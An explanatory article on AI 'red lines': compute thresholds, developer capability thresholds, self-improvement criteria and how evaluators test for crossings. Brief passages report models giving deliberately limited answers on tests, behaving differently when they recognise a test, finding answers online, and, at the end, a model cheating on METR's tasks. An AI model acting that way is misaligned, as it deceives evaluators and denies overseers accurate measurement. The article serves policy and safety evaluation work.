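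The lowest line, 10^22, takes account of what hobbyists can afford. The draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. The limit makes illegal training on unmonitored chips very slow, but inspectors would have to find and monitor the larger clusters.

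Two other rules in the draft are meant to stop developers from reporting a smaller total by using low-precision numbers, which chips process faster, or by calling part of the work something other than training. The first counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. The second defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task.

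### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Suppose an ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, the EU threshold. If the requirement falls 3-fold each year, the ability will take 10^25/9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years. If it falls 6-fold each year, the ability will take 10^25/36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold for MIRI's ban.

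Estimates of the real rate in earlier studies range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The table shows what this range means for an ability that now takes 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough | Time until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
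| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

At the slow end of the range, governments could keep a threshold useful by revising it every year or two. At the fast end, in less than two years 16 unmonitored chips would be enough to produce an ability that only a frontier developer could produce today. The calculation also assumes steady progress, which is unrealistic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A rate measured on one ability may not apply to another, such as planning a cyberattack.

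Officials raised the export limits because powerful computers became common, but an AI threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering the same ability. Each reduction would apply to more developers, including some who had been training legally the year before, and they would have good commercial reasons to resist. A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

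MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as training. Scher and colleagues concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous without it. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder for them to prove that nobody is doing prohibited research. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, adds that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, each of them legal. The total would still break the ban, but the authorities might never find out, so the problem that defeated MTOPS would return in a different form.

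### Computing spent after training

Training compute also doesn't measure much of what developers and users do with a finished model. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and can substantially change what a model will do. Developers can also use distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to get similar abilities with much less compute. EU guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another company's model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so most fine-tuning falls far below that threshold.

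A model can also do better by using more computing on each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and selecting the best. Ansari suggests that a model that works this way might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. This is a possibility he raises, not a measurement, but if he is right, two models with the same ability could fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The EU, US and British thresholds he compares impose no duties based on the computing a model uses after training.

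MIRI's draft covers fine-tuning but generally lets people run existing models as much as they like. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of extra computing require large clusters, because inspectors would already be monitoring those. He is less hopeful about a model that is dangerous in ordinary use. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Governments could also try to limit the computing used to run models, but the total depends on how many people use a model and for how long, so a popular homework assistant could easily use more computing than a model helping one person design a weapon.

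### Compute as a first filter

Experts disagree about how much to rely on compute thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements in the autumn of 2024. Some valued compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others objected that developers can game them and that they quickly become ineffective. But the experts widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The survey is two years old and fewer than half of those invited took part, but advances in efficiency and reasoning since then have mostly strengthened the case against relying on compute alone.

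Compute is more useful for deciding which models need a closer look, a role that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls an "initial filter". A developer can estimate the total before training starts, while an authority still has time to act. Most AI projects fall far below any proposed line, so their developers would not have to do anything. Mistakes also do less harm. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to run some tests, whereas under a ban the public would lose the model. Governments can therefore set the threshold much lower for a filter than for a ban.

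A filter still needs a second way to catch models below the line, such as the Commission's power to designate them. Otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by training efficiently. One proposal is to count "effective compute", which multiplies the actual operations by a factor that accounts for better algorithms. But at the rates in Barnett's range, that factor could be anywhere from 9 to 3,600 after two years, so two governments could agree on how many operations a developer had performed and still disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

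Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but they settled for a limit on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

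## Stating a dangerous capability before any system has it

Governments would have less need to limit compute if they could define the dangerous capability itself and ban it. Sarin already existed when diplomats listed nerve agents, but a red line on fully automated AI research has to describe something no system can do yet. The description must be precise enough that people who disagree about AI will all recognise the capability when a system has it.

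### From an unacceptable harm to a threshold

The usual advice is to start from the harm and work back to the technology. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers first set a risk threshold, which states how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that AI must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper recommends using this threshold to set capability thresholds, which describe what a system can do, and then relying mainly on those, because nobody can estimate the risk itself reliably enough.

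The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a level of harm that is unacceptable, and how much risk of it to tolerate.
2. Work out the routes by which a person or an AI system could cause that harm.
3. Find what blocks each route today, and the ability that would remove the obstacle.
4. Describe that ability so that a tester could look for it.
5. Set the threshold some way short of it.

The first step is a value judgement about how much harm to guard against, and people have set very different thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion of damage, or a "nontrivial"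 likelihood of doing more than $100 billion.

The later steps depend heavily on guesses. Suppose a government decides that AI must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 1 in 1,000. If *N* people attempt such an attack each year, and AI raises each person's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the yearly chance rises by roughly *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). AI may then add at most 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance if ten people try each year, but only 1 in 100,000 if a hundred do. Nobody knows how many people would try, so the per-person threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

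No trial could detect a change that small either. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 novices would succeed, testers would need about 30,000 volunteers to try and all of them to fail. Drafters therefore tend to describe a much larger ability, such as giving a novice a "substantial" chance of success. If substantial means 10 percent, ten attempts a year would lead to about one successful attack a year, a thousand times the risk the government in the example was willing to accept.

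The second step is also difficult because the stages of an attack depend on one another. Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all attackers get through each one. If success at each stage is independent, about 3 percent get through all five. If the same capable half succeeds every time, 50 percent do. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that might be related.

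The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that AI has no long record of accidents to learn from and may fail in ways nobody has seen. More data may help less than expected. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers start using AI routinely, it will become harder to know what they could have done without it.

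The margin in the fifth step allows for progress between tests. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and a developer tests every six months, that length will grow about 2.8-fold between tests. A threshold set at the dangerous level would often give no warning, so the developer would have to set it at about a third of that level. The margin also has to cover whatever testers miss and users later discover, and nobody can calculate that in advance.

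Experts seem to prefer basing capability thresholds on models of specific threats over deriving them from risk thresholds. In the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, support for using threat models averaged 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, while support for using risk thresholds averaged 0.54. Respondents from the private sector were about neutral on using risk thresholds.

### Tripwires

Karnofsky tries to work through the whole procedure in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He calls the resulting thresholds tripwires and uses them in commitments of the form "if a model has this ability, these protections must be in place". A developer that cannot provide the protections must delay. Besides the damage test, he wanted each tripwire to have a plausible route to harm, to need protections that take a long time to prepare, to be clear enough that testers know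 what to look for, and to describe an ability that might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky excludes problems that don't require preparation. He sees no reason for an elaborate commitment if a developer could fix the problem cheaply and quickly. He also leaves out fraud that banks could learn to stop before the losses became very large.

He ends up with six abilities:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
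- raising a moderately funded state weapons programme to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023;
- raising such a state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services;
- finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper for each person persuaded;
- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up.

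The first capability is described most fully. The AI must advise as well as a human expert would, so that someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep relevant expertise, has a substantial chance of success. A drafter can argue about each of these conditions separately, which is an improvement on a ban on systems that "facilitate" weapons.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For the first tripwire, novices with AI help would attempt laboratory tasks as hard as making a weapon, but with a harmless substitute. Cheaper tests can serve as early checks, because a model that fails an easy prerequisite would presumably fail the full task. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that developers should then act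 as if the model probably has the ability.

He acknowledges that much of the list is guesswork. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates, and none of the threats had yet received an in-depth public analysis. Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars, so a comparable figure for a biological weapon is plausible. He concedes that the case for the cyber tripwires is weaker. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but in many years no attack reaches that scale, and AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He offers no figure for automated research, only scenarios that he calls speculative and highly debatable. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

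The choice of domains is also open to dispute. Karnofsky includes persuasion, although he thinks the best response to a persuasive model might be to let everyone use it, so that rule-breakers gain no advantage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

### How developers word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the first serious threshold in each of three companies' 2025 policies. Italics mark words that the policies leave undefined or only partly defined.

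| | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Gives *novices* *meaningful* help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Removes *bottlenecks* to large-scale operations, for instance by automating attacks on *reasonably hardened* targets | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a *highly performant* mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
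| Anthropic | *Significantly* helps people with *basic technical backgrounds* make and use such weapons | No formal threshold | Fully automates the work of an *entry-level* remote researcher at Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with *low to medium* resources enough help to add expected harm at *severe* scale | Helps with *high-impact* attacks enough to add expected harm at *severe* scale | Makes AI progress *substantially* faster than in the past |

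"Significantly" does not specify how large an improvement must be, or whether to measure it as a ratio or an absolute difference. A model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand increases it tenfold, but is far less dangerous than one that doubles it from 10 to 20 percent. Google DeepMind's wording points to the absolute difference, since it refers to added expected harm, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's does not specify either measure. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that phrases like "meaningful uplift" identify the right worry but are too loose for consistent enforcement.

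"Novice" is a little clearer. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. But a microbiology graduate already knows how to grow a culture, while a civil engineer would have to learn it from the model. Whether a model crosses the line could therefore depend on which of them volunteers for the test.

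A comparison also needs a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's reference to the tools available in 2021. Google's earlier wording, which Karnofsky quotes, compared a model with "other means" of causing harm, which would come to include rival companies' models. If each of five successive releases made a novice 20 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, the total increase would be about 2.5-fold, even if no single release looked significant.

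The thresholds for automated research compare a system with the company's own staff. This makes sense for a manager at OpenAI, who knows roughly what a mid-career engineer contributes, but a regulator in another country could hardly apply it. Two companies with different staff would also have different thresholds.

OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", for abilities that could open new routes to severe harm. One way a model can reach this level in cyber attack is by being able to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers do not know about, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This criterion is closer to a usable line because an exploit either works or it doesn't, though "many" and "hardened" still leave room for judgement. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model, it relied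 on expert assessments as well as test results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its levels as "thresholds we can measure". But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the tests in detail. The same wording could therefore become easier or harder to satisfy as the company changes its tests. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that companies alone should set thresholds drew the strongest disagreement of any, with an average score of −1.43.

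### Self-improvement in several versions

Drafters have tried harder to define a line on self-improvement than most others, so it is a good example of what extra precision achieves.

| Version | What crosses the line | Who could measure it | When they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Anyone with enough access to test the model | Before harm occurs, unless the system hides the ability |
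| OpenAI, 2025, early indicator | A "superhuman" research-scientist agent | OpenAI, by a criterion it has not published | In principle, before progress speeds up |
| OpenAI, 2025, late indicator | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | OpenAI, from internal records | Months after the speed-up began |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Growth of roughly 1,000-fold in effective training compute in a year, observed or projected | Nobody alone, since it concerns the world's most capable model | After a year, or earlier from a projection |
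| Anthropic, at present | A sustained doubling in the pace of progress | Mainly the developer, for models it has not released | Once the doubling has lasted long enough to count as sustained |

The Beijing statement draws its line at human permission. This helps because permission is either given or not, and a record can show which. But an engineer could approve a month of automated research with one click, so a company could automate its whole laboratory and arguably comply. On a stricter reading, the statement's words "able to" would rule out any system that could do the work unaided, whether or not anyone had approved it. The word "improve" is also a problem, because it could cover software that nobody wants to ban. For example, a compiler, which turns code into a running program, can make an AI system's code faster.

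OpenAI's late indicator is based on how fast AI improves rather than on whether the improvement was permitted. Its example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. The indicator leaves less room for argument than the Beijing wording, but it would show a crossing very late. If the "several months" that this pace must last means between three and six, OpenAI would have produced roughly three to six new generations before it could be sure that it had crossed the line. At the 2024 pace, that much progress would have taken 15 to 30 months. By the time of OpenAI's promised halt, the system it had to safeguard would therefore be several generations ahead of the one that first caused alarm.

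The early indicator is meant to solve this, but it depends on what "superhuman" means. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to specify what more would count as superhuman. It also notes that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and OpenAI alone would decide whether it had to stop.

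Anthropic's 2025 threshold was the most quantitative. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth in one year, which is 35², or 1,225-fold, and rounded this to 1,000. Unlike OpenAI's late indicator, this test let Anthropic act on a projection.

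The threshold is an exact figure, but yearly gains from better algorithms may be anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a developer uses 20 times as many operations in one year as in the year before, its effective compute has grown 60-fold at the low estimate, which is not unusual, or 1,200-fold at the high estimate, which is enough to reach the threshold. The test also doesn't take into account the cause of the growth, so a company could reach the threshold by buying enough chips, without automating any research.

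Anthropic's present yardstick keeps the same idea, a doubling of the pace to two years' progress in one, but drops the 1,000-fold figure. It is easier to understand but less specific. A doubling that lasts one quarter might reflect a lucky discovery, and waiting a year to be certain would bring back the delay in OpenAI's version. Anthropic's line is also much lower than OpenAI's, although both companies are trying to describe the same danger. If AI made progress three times as fast for a year, it would cross Anthropic's line but not OpenAI's. Some organisers of the Global Call have suggested merging the companies' lines on self-improvement into one standard, but they would first have to choose between Anthropic's twofold increase and OpenAI's fivefold one.

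### What AI researchers think of such a line

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers whether there should be any red lines for AI that automates AI research. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

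Twenty of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split over red lines, and even the supporters expected problems. One problem was how to specify them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, and the milestones that participants proposed illustrate this. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, which a tester could check, but a model could write that much code while people still chose every experiment. Others mentioned success in mathematics competitions, and AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time of the interviews. A red line at that level would have required a drastic response to a system that could not run a laboratory.

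The history of the self-improvement line partly supports the forecaster. The Beijing wording closely reflects the fear that humans will lose control, but hardly anyone could apply it consistently. Anthropic's 1,000-fold test has a number, but a large purchase of chips might trigger it. The problem is less severe for weapons, where a test can resemble the feared event quite closely. A novice who makes a harmless substitute for a pathogen has done much of what a terrorist would have to do. Nobody can rehearse runaway self-improvement as safely or completely.

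Participants also worried about timing. One said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work, while lines drawn too late are "useless when you actually need them". A researcher at a frontier company expected that developers might reach a threshold such as automated AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm without any benefit. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

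Some participants preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and to tell outsiders more about the models they use internally. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" participants supported such measures, but only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. The two proposals are compatible. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders might therefore never learn that a company had crossed a line unless it had to report its progress. But if governments relied on reporting alone, they would still have to agree on a response after the danger had appeared, and the participants' most common worries included AI moving faster than institutions can adapt.

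The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers hold them. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to help classify people's positions. The questions were about AI self-improvement, so the doubts may not apply to a red line on nerve agents.

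### Does a red line need a clear trigger?

In an online debate with one of the Global Call's organisers, a critic argued more broadly that a red line needs an identifiable threshold followed by drastic action, and that almost none of the campaign's examples has such a threshold. He said that models already give some help relevant to weapons of mass destruction, so that line may have been crossed, and that they improve steadily on tests of self-replication without any obvious point at which to stop them. He made up three lines in the same style, against AI that threatens jobs, spreads inaccurate information or takes water from communities with shortages. He thought all three would be terrible policies, but he could find nothing in their form that distinguished them from the campaign's examples. He also feared that people had signed the call with very different rules in mind.

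The organiser replied that the call was a first step and that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants choose a maximum probability of catastrophe. They could have chosen one ten times higher or lower, but what matters is that a limit exists. If AI advances gradually, there will be no obvious stopping point, so people have to create one. A treaty could name the danger and leave a technical body to define the exact test and update it. He cited OpenAI's Critical thresholds as examples that were already precise.

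The critic is right about the published examples, and Schelling's work on tacit limits also supports him. But the goal of the Global Call is a negotiated treaty, and negotiators have made arbitrary numbers work, as with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The critic's parodies show that a list of dangers still has to be turned into rules, but they don't show that this is impossible.

The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks because there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure for AI. Two honest experts could give estimates for the same model that differ by several orders of magnitude. Safety standards for airliners limit catastrophic failures of a system to about one in a billion flight hours. That number is arbitrary, but engineers can test parts until they break, combine the failure rates and compare the results with decades of flights.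 A regulator can then refuse to certify an aircraft that exceeds the limit. The organiser is right that an arbitrary limit can work, but only if people can measure what it limits.

His proposal for a technical body would partly make up for this. He suggested, for instance, a ban on releasing any system that an expert panel judges to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. The panel's decision would be a clear trigger, but developers could not predict it before spending billions on a model, and governments would fight over who sat on the panel because its members would decide what the treaty left vague. States have accepted these drawbacks in some treaties, but they have to trust the technical body more than they trust each other.

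GPT-2 is the standard example of the risk of drawing a line too early. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of the text generator because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Far more capable models are now in everyday use. The organiser himself has written that a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, although he thinks caution was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

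The GPT-2 case is stronger evidence against early bans than against early caution. OpenAI's restraint delayed the release of a text generator by nine months, but a treaty banning such models might have lasted for years, because governments are usually slow to reopen treaties. The five-step procedure would have offered some protection against a premature ban, since it is hard to describe how GPT-2 could cause $10 billion of damage. It would not have ruled one out, because people who fear a new technology can usually imagine some route to that much damage, and the estimates are uncertain enough to support them.

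If a line is drawn too late, people may already have downloaded a dangerous model, and nobody can recall it. Drafters can reduce the risk of acting too early or too late by attaching mild duties to an early threshold and a ban to a later one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says developers' frameworks typically use two types of threshold in sequence, and governments could do the same. Outside testing and reporting might begin when a model can help a novice with a few difficult steps towards a weapon, and the ban might apply when it can guide a novice through all of them. Negotiators would still have to agree on the threshold for the ban, but they would have results from real models to discuss.

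## Testing whether a system has crossed the line

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, testers choose tasks that represent the dangerous ability and try to get the model's best performance on them. They compare the results with what people can do without the model, then decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. The choices made at each step can change the verdict, and most published thresholds leave those choices to the tester.

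### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, so testers use substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, explains how the company chose them for cyber attacks. OpenAI studied past incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced, exploitable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It then matched each skill to a test. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. A second test measures how consistently it can exploit real flaws in web applications, and a third requires it to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

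All three tests omit much of what makes a real attack difficult. The capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, the second test covers only web applications, and the simulated network has no defenders and less clutter than a real one. OpenAI therefore treats success on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for its High level of cyber capability. A failure is more informative than a pass, as with the cheaper tests that Karnofsky describes.

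This worked well while models kept failing. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of autonomy. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay arguing that AI has already crossed most proposed red lines, quotes the company's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". According to a reader's comment on the essay, Anthropic then asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level worker within three months. Five said yes or probably, and Anthropic interviewed those five again but not the eleven who had said no. If that account is right, the follow-up could only reduce the number of people who thought the model had crossed the line.

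### Drawing out the best performance

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because it refuses, lacks a suitable tool or runs out of time. Elicitation is the effort to remove those other causes. It matters because criminals may spend months finding prompts and tools that a tester did not think of.

In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, using a "helpful-only" version trained further so that it would rarely refuse. OpenAI also tried different prompts and supporting software, but still described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. A later model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, looked less capable than it was on one biology test because it refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time. OpenAI now counts such responses as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold,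 so any error is on the side of caution.

The amount of computing that testers allow also affects the result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests in which each model could use only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Under this cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI keeps the cap to compare new models with old ones. A treaty body would have a different purpose and would have to decide whether to give a model the computing budget of a teenager or of an intelligence service.

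Testers can also overestimate a model. ChatGPT agent could sometimes find the answers to test questions online, which would raise its score even if it couldn't work them out itself. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A red line at "expert performance" would have to specify whether it means one expert or several. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, every model in OpenAI's July 2025 report scored above 63 percent, the level of a strong individual expert with a PhD, but none scored above 80 percent, the level experts reached by consensus.

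### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

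Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

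Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The researchers told the participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

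Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

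A pooled analysis of all five tasks, which was not planned in advance, suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling (a ratio of 2) are well within that interval. The analysis gives an 85 percent probability that AI helps at least a little. But if a treaty defined "significant uplift" as a doubling, the trial could not show whether these models met that definition.

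An absolute threshold would have been no easier to test. Suppose the line were a 10 percent chance that a novice with AI completes the sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 13 percent, so the result could fall on either side of the line. Researchers would need just over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6 percent that succeeded without AI.

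Smaller measures did favour AI. The AI group grew cells more often (69 percent against 55 percent, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, which novices were poorly equipped to notice, and both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. The choice of measure therefore also affects the verdict. Someone who got further before the eight-week trial ended might have finished with another month, and a terrorist group could take that extra time.

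The trial also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. It began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and the results came out the following February, by which time developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Novices may have become better at using AI since then, and a determined group could build better tools around it. But the participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to join the steps into one project, so the trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face.

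Finding a comparison group that doesn't use AI will get harder. Four members of the internet-only group reported using AI occasionally, even though AI sites were blocked on participants' devices and on the network. As AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software, a "no-AI" baseline group will become less and less like the people a government is worried about.

### Three successes in ten, then six

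Computer attacks are easier to test because a tester can run a model again without recruiting anyone. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the newer one is twice as good.

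If a model's true chance of success is *p*, the number of successes in ten independent attempts follows a binomial distribution. The lower end of an exact 95 percent confidence interval is the value of *p* at which a result at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is the value at which a result at least as low would be equally rare. The table gives the intervals for the two versions and for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first report.

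| Model | Attacks completed | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would appear about 37 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before, which suggests that it was better. Even Opus 4.6 might have been able to complete the first attack, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time.

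Suppose a treaty had prohibited any model that "can complete the attack". If one success is enough, the earlier version of Mythos Preview crossed the line before AISI tested it, because it already had the ability that the test revealed. If "can" means more often than not, the newer version is more likely to have crossed the line, but its true success rate may be below half and the earlier version's may be above half. If inspectors have to be confident that the rate exceeds half, neither version crossed the line. In ten attempts, a model would have to succeed at least nine times for the whole confidence interval to lie above 50 percent.

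Drafters can settle this by specifying a success rate and a number of attempts. About 100 attempts would usually give a margin of error of 10 percentage points or less. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 10 billion tokens for one model and one simulation. The text would also have to specify the token limit, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's.

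The success rate that should count as crossing the line depends on what happens to the attacker after a failure. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. That is alarming if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but much less so if the first failure alerts the defenders. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even running it 100 times would not show which case applies to a well-protected company.

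Versions of a model with the same name can differ in capability, which can cause confusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early internal version, and that the version released to Anthropic's partners was much stronger. An agreement would therefore have to apply to a particular set of weights and require a new test after any substantial further training.

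### How to score a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test included more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

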